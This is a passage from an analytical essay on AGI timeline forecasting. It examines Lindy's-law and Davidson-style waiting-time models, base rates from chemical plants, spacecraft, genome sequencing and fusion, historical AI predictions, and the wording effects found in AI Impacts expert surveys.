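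Davidson deliberately left the number of remaining goals out of his main estimate to avoid judging how far the field had come. But knowing that number would change the estimate more than almost anything he included. A forecaster who could show that three independent goals remained would have good reason to ignore his 8% estimate.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If AGI required meeting a thousand goals and researchers had met 997 of them, this model would rate the last three as hard as if researchers had met none. In practice, the methods and computers used to meet the 997 would probably help with the rest.

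### Waiting for the next breakthrough

People who doubt that AGI is near often name a missing goal of a particular kind. They say that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can't become AGI, so somebody must first invent a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and denies that it makes AGI distant. His argument goes like this:

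1. The missing paradigm is no bigger a step than the ones that led to today's systems. The brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Sceptics mostly think the field went wrong later, with the transformer, the network design on which large language models run.
2. The wait for the next discovery of a given size is likely to be about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years earlier, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years earlier.
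3. Discoveries don't come more slowly as a field matures, because more researchers make up for the harder problems.
4. Companies could scale up a new paradigm quickly, because they already have the computers.

The second premise is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for how long things last. In the form Alexander uses, if t years have passed, the chance of waiting more than r further years is t/(t + r). Nine years after the transformer, the chance of waiting more than nine further years for a new paradigm is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years. For a step as big as deep learning, the 25% mark comes after about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI requires a new paradigm should give AGI a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when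 people who think language models are enough expect it.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion post on Astral Codex Ten from the same month, uses a geyser to explain why the past wait should predict the future one. If a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to walk past in the last hour before the next eruption. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. Alexander recommends this rule only under "true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better.

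### Davidson's formula without the prior

Davidson's formula gives the chance of a breakthrough within the next m years, after n years without one, as m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m), where X − 1 represents the difficulty the forecaster expected at the outset. Alexander's rule omits X − 1, which leaves m ÷ (n + m). Laplace's rule approaches the same formula as its trials become shorter.

Lindy's law leaves out the original expectation of how long something will last, which matters most when little time has passed. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Lindy's law puts the chance that it will come down within another month at 50%, which is far too high because buildings usually last much longer. The law works well once the wait has been much longer than anyone expected, because the original expectation then hardly matters.

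Alexander's list of landmarks allows a rough check of whether nine years is long by that standard. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network from 1967, and the transformer came seven years after deep learning. If a forecaster in 2017 had expected a median wait of seven years, the full formula would now give a 25% chance within 5.3 years and a median remaining wait of 16 years. If the forecaster had expected 43 years, those figures would be 17 and 52 years.

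The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule in 1993 for predicting how long almost anything would last, on the grounds that the moment of observation is not special. The physicist Carlton Caves objected to it long before the argument about language models. His *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) says that nothing justifies applying the rule indiscriminately. An earlier critique under the same title explains that learning something's age can only update what the observer already believed about its lifetime. Gott's rule therefore follows only from one particular prior, which Alexander's readers don't have to accept.

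The estimates also depend on how the law is defined. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but his numbers are medians. Under t/(t + r) the average wait is infinite, because very long waits remain too likely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law by the average, with expected remaining life proportional to age. Making the average wait equal to the time already elapsed requires squaring Alexander's fraction, which lowers the 25% mark from three years to 1.4 and the median from nine years to 3.7. This is equivalent to using two virtual successes in Davidson's framework. Half a virtual success, the low end of the range Davidson favours, gives seven years for the 25% mark and 27 for the median.

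### What the sceptics say is missing

Alexander names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus as the leading believers in a new paradigm. LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on convolutional networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that language models are helpless in the physical world because they can't predict what their actions will do (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He wants to build world models, which would plan by predicting how a possible action would change the current state of the world. They would learn from video, audio and other noisy data as well as text. At Davos in January, he said that training on text alone would never reach human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). As evidence, he cites the lack of domestic robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere, among other things (The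 Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*).

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a longer list. In *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview from Antithesis, he mentions better ways to build world models, reasoning about time and space, and extracting structured representations from raw data. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and variables. In *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he told Axios that language models at least give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like.

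In a World Science Festival discussion, Marcus said that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the "harness", the ordinary code around a language model, such as loops and Python interpreters. He counts this code as symbolic AI. If he is right, part of his new paradigm is already in use, but nobody has added it to the list of landmarks.

### Which clock, and how many breakthroughs?

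Alexander's numbers depend heavily on which past discovery starts the clock. His own list offers several:

| Last comparable discovery | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

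Choosing a row requires judging how big the missing piece is, so the estimate still depends on how much research remains. LeCun's position suggests the second row, since he rejects language models but keeps deep learning. Marcus is harder to place because he wants to add something that isn't deep learning.

Another problem with measuring from the last success is that Alexander counts from when researchers reached a different goal, while Davidson counts from when people begin trying to reach the goal being forecast. Researchers were trying to give machines structured representations decades before 2017, and they did not start over when the transformer was invented. If the count for that goal starts in 1956, the chance of success within three years is 3/73, or 4%, instead of 25%.

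Someone who prefers to count discoveries of any kind should at least count all of them. If the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer are the three big successes in 70 years of AI, the chance of waiting more than r years for another is (70/(70 + r))³, because adding successes to Davidson's formula works like adding virtual ones. That gives a 12% chance of another big success within three years and a median wait of 18 years. The early decades had few researchers and tiny computers, so they seem to be weak evidence about the present rate, which is a reason to put the true figure above 12%.

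Alexander also assumes that one breakthrough will be enough. If AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, and nine years have passed without either, Lindy's law gives each a 25% chance of arriving within three years, so the chance of both is 1/16, or 6%. If it needs three, the chance is 1/64, under 2%, and it takes fifteen years rather than three to reach 25%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for Marcus's list, because his items overlap. A system with a good model of the world would presumably also reason better about time and space. But Lindy's law can't be used to estimate how many breakthroughs are left, and a new paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer could arrive next year and solve some other problem.

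The rule t/(t + r) fails if the breakthroughs have to come one after another. When researchers start on a new problem, t is zero, so the rule gives zero probability of any wait. A forecast then requires a prior expectation of the problem's difficulty.

### Harder problems and time to scale up

Davidson's model gives some support to the third premise, that discoveries keep coming at a steady rate. It assumes that each 1% increase in total research has the same chance of success, so a research workforce that grows at a constant rate produces a constant chance each year. If growth speeds up, as Alexander expects once AI systems contribute to research, the waits shorten. Doubling the growth rate from now on would roughly halve them, to 1.5 years for the 25% mark and 4.5 years for the median. If growth stops, each further year adds a smaller percentage to the total, and the waits lengthen.

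Alexander goes too far when he calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait. Faster research shortens the expected wait, but putting back the missing prior lengthens it by an unknown amount. His landmarks don't show a constant rate either, since the gaps after 1967 are 43, seven, five and two years. Discovery may be accelerating, or people may simply remember recent steps in more detail and list smaller ones.

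He also argues that the leading companies will not risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If so, few of their researchers are looking for one now. The search might speed up sharply when scaling stalls, but until then the field does less of the relevant research each year than its size suggests.

The last premise is about what happens after the discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on it. Alexander says most of this time went into scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. That is plausible for computing power but less clear for data, since LeCun's world models would need large amounts of material that language-model developers tend to ignore.

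Any delay between a new paradigm and AGI adds directly to the forecast. If the delay were two years, the 25% mark for AGI would move from three years to five. If it were five years, the time between the transformer and ChatGPT, the mark would move to eight.

LeCun's forecast fits the longer delay. He told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on "a good path" to human-level intelligence. Alexander's rule gives a new paradigm a 36% chance of arriving in that time, so the two may disagree less about when it will arrive than about how much work will follow. LeCun also cites a base rate for the remaining work, saying that in 70 years of AI the problem has "always been much harder than we thought".

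## What past projects and technology forecasts show

Base rates show how long similar efforts took, but not why. A late project may have moved slowly through the work its planners listed, or it may have run into necessary work that nobody had listed. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to compare the work that was done with a record, written when the project was planned, of what the planners thought they had to do. Such records are rare, and some of the best come from industries that lose a lot of money when an estimate is wrong.

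### What cost estimates for new chemical plants left out

During the 1970s, the estimated cost of synthetic fuel plants rose year after year, much faster than inflation. The US Department of Energy paid RAND to find out why, and RAND began by reviewing the literature. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) found the same main sources of error in estimates for weapons, public works and energy plants: the system was vaguely defined when its cost was estimated, it was changed later, and it used new technology.

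Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, then tested these ideas on existing plants. Thirty-four companies supplied confidential records on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada, with over 400 items for each plant. Most were pioneer plants, meaning that some of their technology was new to commercial production. The researchers asked the companies not to choose a plant just because its costs had gone wrong. Their cost analysis covers 40 of the plants and uses 106 estimates made at different stages of the projects.

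They compared each estimate with the final cost after removing the effects of unexpected inflation, strikes, bad weather, regulations introduced after the estimate, and owners' decisions to change a plant's capacity or products. They called the remaining gap cost growth. Much of it was the cost of unlisted work, which engineers found they needed only as the design advanced, such as adding a unit to remove impurities or switching to a more expensive material to resist corrosion.

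The earliest estimates, made during research and development, covered only 49% of the final cost on average. Estimates made at the end of project definition, when planners settle the layout and main equipment, covered 78%, and those made with the engineering nearly complete covered 93%. The industry usually assumed that estimates would be too high as often as too low, by up to about 40% at first and 5% by the end.

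Cost growth made up nearly three quarters of the average shortfall, though people in the industry often blamed outside events. Inflation, new regulations, owners' changes of plan, strikes and weather together made up the rest.

Merrow and colleagues scored how well each project was defined on a scale from 2 (best) to 8 (worst). Half of the score depended on how far the engineering had progressed and half on how much the estimators knew about the site, including its soil, the layout of the units and the environmental rules. They measured new technology mainly by the share of the estimated cost in process steps nobody had used commercially.

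The share of new technology alone accounts for 28% of the variance in how much of the final cost an estimate covered, and the stage of engineering alone accounts for 42%. (These are the squares of the correlations, 0.53 and 0.65.) Adding the two percentages would count some error twice, because new technology also makes a project harder to define. Project definition, new technology and a rating of problems with impurities together account for 73%. The full model adds the plant's complexity, the completeness of the estimate and an extra penalty for poor definition while the process is still in development, and accounts for 83%.

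The full model's coefficients allow a comparison of three imaginary plants, each with six process steps and an equally complete estimate:

| Plant | Share of final cost that the estimate covers | Final cost if the estimate is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Proven process, well defined | 97% | $103 million |
| Half the cost in new technology, well defined, tested near full scale | 76% | $132 million |
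| Half the cost in new technology, barely defined, still in development | 43% | $231 million |

The rows assume a definition score of 3 for the well-defined plants and 7 for the other, and moderate impurity problems in the two plants with new technology. Better preparation closes about 60% of the gap between the worst case and the proven process. So planners could have found much of the missing work before construction, but with new technology the estimate still falls well short even after thorough planning.

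The 83% figure probably makes the model look better than it is. Merrow and colleagues tried many combinations of variables on only 40 plants, and company engineers rated the impurity problems after learning how each plant had turned out. Cost growth also includes items that were on the list but cost more than expected. Merrow and colleagues warn against applying the exact coefficients to other plants.

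Some of the missing work was discovered only after construction. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their design capacity in the second six months after start-up. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94% of capacity, and the others averaged 66%. The number of new steps predicted poor performance better than their share of all the steps did. In a continuous process, one failed unit can stop the whole plant, so having many familiar steps doesn't offset the risk from a few new ones.

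### Readiness levels and late spacecraft

Space agencies use a standard scale of technology readiness levels to rate how mature a technology is. NASA's levels run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has flown successful missions. In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) used records from 28 NASA programmes to see whether those that start with less mature technology fall further behind schedule. They measured slip as the extra time a programme took, as a percentage of its original schedule.

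| Level at the start | What engineers had shown | Mean slip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | 78% |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | 57% |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | 20% |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | 19% |
| 8 | The finished system has qualified for flight | 7% |

A 78% slip turns a five-year schedule into almost nine years. Slips varied widely around the averages. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time, and the curve that Dubos and colleagues fitted to the worst cases is about two and a half times as high as their curve for the means. The slips include delays of every kind, so they don't separate missing work from slow work as cleanly as RAND's figures do.

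A curve fitted to the mean slips reportedly explained 94% of the variation in them. But the curve has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five averages. Averaging the programmes at each level had already removed most of the differences between them.

Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the same 28 programmes and challenged the analysis. His own regression explained only 26% of the variation in schedule change, according to El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*. In 2009 he had repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues with a correction for the small number of data points, and got 52% and 2% instead of their much higher figures. Readiness may therefore be a useful guide to the average programme while leaving most of the variation between programmes unexplained.

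*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a larger study, of 62 US defence programmes, that supports the general pattern. Programmes that had reached technology readiness level 7 when system development began finished practically on time and on budget, while the others were 20 months late on average.

Conrow's other objection is that the levels are only an order, like the letters of the alphabet. A technology at level 6 has not completed six ninths of the work. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, likewise note that the steps vary in size and follow no consistent unit. Conrow asked experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels and fitted a formula to their answers:

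adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × level³

This puts level 6 at 2.9 and level 9 at 9.1, so a technology two thirds of the way up the official scale is only about a third of the way up the adjusted one. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that even the adjusted scale has a clear meaning, since maturity has several dimensions and experts may not agree on what "2.5 times more mature" means. They also point out that the levels record what engineers have achieved, not how hard the remaining work will be. A technology at level 6 may still need longer and more costly development than one at level 2.

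They also tested whether early speed predicts later speed, using the histories of 19 aeronautical technologies. Technologies that moved quickly from level 2 to level 3 also tended to move quickly from level 3 to level 4, with a correlation of 0.9. After level 6, the pace of progress was almost unrelated to the early pace, perhaps because the work passes from research laboratories to the people who build operational systems. The data for the late stages cover only about a dozen technologies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one kind of work will move at the same pace as another. For example, the tiltrotor, the technology behind the V-22 Osprey aircraft, took six years to climb from level 1 to level 5 and then 22 years to reach level 6.

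Readiness levels can also miss the work of fitting components together. An oil-industry consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that two pieces of equipment assessed separately often don't fit together or need several rounds of changes. In RAND's data, plants that linked proven steps in new ways tended to perform worse, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

### Counting base pairs

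Unlike most research programmes, the Human Genome Project had a reliable count of the remaining work. Its goal was to read the sequence of human DNA, which has roughly three billion base pairs, the chemical "letters" of the genome. The project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year schedule and a budget of about $3 billion.

By late 1998, eight years into the Human Genome Project, the laboratories had finished about 6% of the sequence. At that average pace, the rest would have taken another 125 years. They announced completion in April 2003, two years ahead of schedule, after averaging about 25 times their earlier pace over the last four and a half years. The project had spent much of its early effort on maps of the chromosomes and on cheaper methods, and from 1998 it also had a commercial rival, Celera. The planners were very uncertain about the pace, but they knew how many base pairs they had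 to read, so they could tell what pace they needed and whether they were approaching it.

The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. The project's definition of "finished" excluded most of these regions. Another group of researchers filled them in using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA, and published the result in 2022. At the pace of 1998–2003, 8% of the genome should have taken about five months. It took nineteen years, partly because far fewer people were working on it, but also because those base pairs were much harder to read, which a count of the remaining base pairs doesn't show.

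### Fusion: too little money or missing physics?

Magnetic fusion researchers use magnetic fields to confine a gas, or plasma, hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. They had no unit for measuring the remaining work, as genome researchers had with the base pair. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of funding. The planners expected a demonstration power plant to operate by 1990 if researchers received as much money as they could usefully spend, and by 1993, 1998 or 2005 at lower levels. At the lowest level, they expected none. Fifty years later, no demonstration plant has been built.

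Many fusion researchers blame low funding for the missed dates. US spending fell below the plan's lowest funding path during the 1980s and stayed there, so the plan never got the funding its dates depended on. On this reading, the planners had a reasonable list of the remaining work, but the pace of research fell sharply. They had predicted that steady low funding would never produce a plant.

The other reading is that the list was wrong. In the early 1980s, experimenters found that plasmas lost their energy faster as the heating power went up. The designers of TFTR, a large American machine, hoped it would produce as much fusion power as it took to heat the plasma, but it produced only a little over a quarter of that in 1994. The European machine JET reached about two thirds in 1997. Another main approach in the 1976 plan, the magnetic mirror, fared worse. The government shut down its largest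 mirror machine in 1986, just after completing it and before running any experiments.

Some of the surprises were helpful discoveries that weren't in the plan. In 1982, researchers at the German machine ASDEX found a state in which the plasma held its energy about twice as long, and later designs have relied on it. High-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986, allow stronger magnets and therefore smaller machines.

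Low funding is enough to explain why no fusion plant operated in 2005, but full funding might not have produced one either. ITER, the international fusion machine under construction in France, is weak evidence for this. Its members committed in 2006 to fund its construction, but in 2024 its managers postponed full fusion operation to 2039, more than a decade later than first planned. Most of the delay came from manufacturing faults, the pandemic and difficulty coordinating seven partners, rather than from new plasma physics.

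Nobody can calculate how much of fusion's delay came from underfunding and how much from missing physics, because the two interact. Larger machines hold their energy longer, so researchers could compensate for worse confinement by building bigger, at much greater cost. The missing physics therefore led planners to underestimate the cost as well as the remaining research. Underfunding probably explains most of the delay relative to the 2005 date, but the 1990 date was probably out of reach on any budget.

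### Early predictions about AI

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as language and forming concepts, and expected a significant advance on at least one. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who attended, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both milestones came about thirty years late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

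The chess prediction was mostly wrong about pace. Claude Shannon had described the basic method in 1950, which was to search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. Deep Blue used a much-improved version of it and examined about 200 million positions a second, which no computer of the 1960s could approach. With vision, the mistake was about how much research remained. In 1966, researchers at MIT gave a group of students the summer to build a significant part of a visual system. The researchers knew that vision was a problem they had to solve, but they underestimated the work by decades. Simon's broader claim, that machines would soon do any work a person can do, depended on many abilities like vision.

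The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought these predictions rested on a basic mistake. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965, he described how work on game playing, translation and problem solving had succeeded quickly at first and then met difficulties that researchers had not foreseen. They had treated each early success as the first part of a continuous path to human intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

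Someone who climbs a tree to reach the moon does get closer to it, and height is a valid measure of that progress. But climbing stops working at the top of the tree, and measuring the height more carefully won't reveal that. To say what share of the work is done, the climber has to know both the total distance and whether climbing can cover it. Treating technology readiness level 6 as two thirds of the way to level 9 is a similar mistake.

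Dreyfus's argument shows that early success doesn't prove a method is on the right path, but it doesn't show that the path is wrong. Someone could have made the same argument about small rockets, which did lead to the moon. To use the argument against a particular method, a critic has to explain what will stop that method. Dreyfus tried to do this, with mixed success.

Armstrong and Sotala, who distinguished forecasts based on grind from those that depend on insight, also examined a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. There was little difference between expert and non-expert predictions, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed. They found no sign that people tend to predict AI will arrive just in time to benefit them personally, as some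 had supposed.

Forecasts that keep placing AI twenty years away don't by themselves show that the forecasters know nothing, since even a careful forecast tends to slip when the remaining work is uncertain. The similarity between expert and non-expert predictions is stronger evidence against the forecasters. If experts understood the remaining work better, their predictions should have differed from everyone else's, and they didn't. This test is crude, because most of the predicted dates hadn't passed and nobody could score them for accuracy.

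### Obstacles that researchers went around

The same history includes research that experts thought necessary but nobody ended up doing. Dreyfus argued that good chess players "zero in" on the promising part of the board rather than counting out thousands of moves, and that they do this using a background awareness he thought digital computers lacked. He may have been right about people, but Deep Blue became the best player in the world without that ability, because fast enough search could replace it.

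Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about translation in 1960. He pointed out that a machine cannot translate "the box was in the pen" without the knowledge that boxes fit in playpens but not in writing pens. He concluded that high-quality automatic translation would need a universal encyclopaedia in machine-readable form, and that building one was hopeless. He was right that translation required this knowledge, but he misjudged the work needed to supply it. Nobody built the encyclopaedia by hand, and language models learned enough from ordinary text to translate such sentences correctly.

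A forecast about the board game Go also got the timing wrong. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. The game has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining search with neural networks that had learned which moves looked promising. Some forecasts since 2016 have also predicted that AI achievements would come later than they did.

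These cases make it hard to apply a single correction to every forecast. Multiplying every predicted wait by four would have fixed Simon and Newell's date for chess but made Hut's date for Go far worse. The people who named an obstacle often described a real weakness in the methods of their time. They wrongly assumed that any solution would have to work the way people do, or the way existing programs did.

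### Which projects leave a record

All these records are selective. RAND's sample consists of plants that companies finished and were willing to discuss, and the researchers left out another 14 because key data were missing. The 19 aeronautical technologies had all reached at least level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley note that this excludes projects that sponsors abandoned early, so the data can't show the risk of never finishing. A forecaster who applies the delays from such a sample will be too optimistic about projects that might fail altogether.

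Famous predictions have the opposite bias, because few people quote forecasts that were roughly right. The Dartmouth proposal and the 1976 fusion plan are remembered partly because they turned out badly. The 95 dated AI predictions also come from people who chose to make one in public. The research group AI Impacts later reanalysed the collection and found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

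The papers on readiness levels also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Bakke and Haskins (2018) found that many of them draw on a few US government programmes, and several use the same NASA database or the same earlier study. Agreement among ten papers may therefore rest on only two or three separate observations.

The biggest difficulty in applying this to AI is that most of the projects were engineering. Their planners knew what a finished plant or spacecraft had to do and had built similar ones before. RAND's figures suggest that research time varies much more than construction time. Construction of the plants took 24 months on average and never more than 53. Research and development averaged 25 months but ranged from zero to 170. Some of that spread reflects differences in plant size, and standard plants needed no research. Even so, the longest research stage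 took nearly seven times the average, compared with just over twice for construction.

The spacecraft data have a similar gap. Dubos and colleagues quote the US Government Accountability Office, which said in 2007 that there is "no way to estimate" how long a satellite will take while its critical technologies are still at an early stage of discovery. They reply that their slip figures quantify this uncertainty, but their programmes start at level 4, when the components already work in a laboratory. If AGI still needs ideas that nobody has had, it is at level 1 or earlier, and the 28 programmes provide no evidence about how long that stage takes.

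## Expert surveys that ask for a date

AI researchers presumably know more than most people about what work remains in their field, and the simplest way to use their knowledge is to ask them for a date.

A single date such as "2045" combines a researcher's beliefs about the pace of research and about how much research remains. If the survey also asks for probabilities, the answers show how unsure the researcher is, but not whether the doubt is about the pace or the remaining research.

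Comparing answers to different questions can reveal more. Suppose researchers give a much later date for one milestone than for another. Both milestones depend on the pace of the same field, so beliefs about today's pace can't explain much of the difference. Either the researchers think the later milestone needs far more work, or the wording affected their answers, or they didn't hold firm views.

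### Who answered, and what they answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four co-authors ran the first of a series of surveys in 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two later rounds. In October 2023 they contacted everyone they could find who had published the year before at six leading venues. They paid participants $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the people they reached.

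A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of both groups, and the biggest difference was that people from industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. The survey under-represents the researchers most likely to have seen unreleased systems. Enthusiasts don't seem to dominate it, since only 7.6% of participants said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. But that also means most of the dates are quick guesses, and the median participant took about 16 minutes over the whole questionnaire. Grace (2025) defends the methods in detail in *FAQ* but still recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

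One group of participants estimated when HLMI would arrive, meaning when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than people. They were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A smaller group estimated when FAOL would arrive, meaning when all occupations would be fully automatable. An occupation counted as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply" than people.

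Grace ran the survey again in 2024. She wrote at the end of October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The survey's latest published forecast dates therefore come from 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### From three answers to one curve

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the participants received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would be until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half received fixed years and estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years.

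Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set, using the gamma distribution, and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The survey's median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a person's answers exactly, and some of the fits were very poor. But curves that matched every answer gave almost the same overall result, and the way the curves are averaged affects that result much more.

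If five of ten researchers are sure that FAOL will arrive by 2060 and the other five are sure that it won't arrive before 2300, their average probability stays at 50% for 240 years, though none of them believes that figure. If one researcher changed sides, the median date would move to 2060 or earlier, or to 2300 or later. The real answers about FAOL are split somewhat like this. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. With the original method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of people gave it almost no chance for centuries.

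So the width of a survey curve combines each expert's doubts about pace and remaining work with the disagreements between experts about both, rather than showing only a typical expert's uncertainty. Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and prefers to take the median probability for each year, though he is far from sure that this is better. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also reports that the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

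### Asking for a year or for a probability

The raw answers, before any curve fitting, show how much depends on the form of the question. These are Adamczewski's medians for 2023:

| What participants had to supply | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
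| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to name either a year or a probability, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Respondents asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and an even chance within 40. The fitted curves show the same doubling, from 17 years to 34.

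The effect also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and in a separate survey from 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of that survey, which was sent to 2,652 machine-learning authors and answered by 20% of them. Respondents who received fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those who received fixed years.

Nobody has shown why this happens. Perhaps people hesitate to put a high probability on any date that a questionnaire proposes, or perhaps "an even chance" prompts them to give a round number like twenty. Either way, the milestone and the state of the field are the same in both forms of the question, so the doubling is measurement error and can't reflect a belief about pace or remaining work. This error is larger than the uncertainty about pace in the worked example of the waiting-time formula, which assumed that forecasters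 know the pace to within a factor of 1.5.

When Grace and colleagues compared people who had received the same form in 2022 and 2023, the 2023 dates were clearly earlier. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37. The view, mentioned by Adamczewski, that expert opinion on the date is "undefined or unstable" may therefore go too far. Changes between surveys with identical wording seem more informative than the level of any one answer.

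Such a change is harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average. A faster expected pace of research could explain both changes, since it takes the most years off the longest waits. A belief that less research remained between the narrower tasks and HLMI could also explain them.

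Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern. Their participants expected several narrower achievements much sooner than the 2016 participants had. The date for an AI-written bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Yet the median for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the median moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. If the shift was real, these researchers may have seen faster progress and concluded that more work remained than they had thought, but their answers to a question about dates can't confirm this.

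### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much bigger. Measured from 2023, the median wait was 24 years for machines that can do every task and 93 years for machines that can take over every occupation. The raw medians in the table differ just as sharply in every row, so neither the averaging nor the form of the question explains the gap. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

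An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would seem able to do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, since its wording requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but there are at least three possible explanations.

Participants' beliefs may be unstable because they have not worked out what either milestone implies. Some of the group's forecasts are hard to reconcile even without FAOL. In 2023 the median date for HLMI came before the dates for fully automating surgeons and AI researchers, although both jobs consist of tasks that HLMI would be able to do. But instability alone would not explain why the difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates goes in the same direction every time.

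The questions that came before the FAOL question may have changed how participants pictured the remaining work. They first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. Participants asked about HLMI did none of this. Someone who hears "every task" may think of the tasks AI is already approaching, whereas someone who has just pictured an operating theatre has several more tasks in mind. In everyday planning, too, people tend to give longer estimates for a job when they list its parts first.

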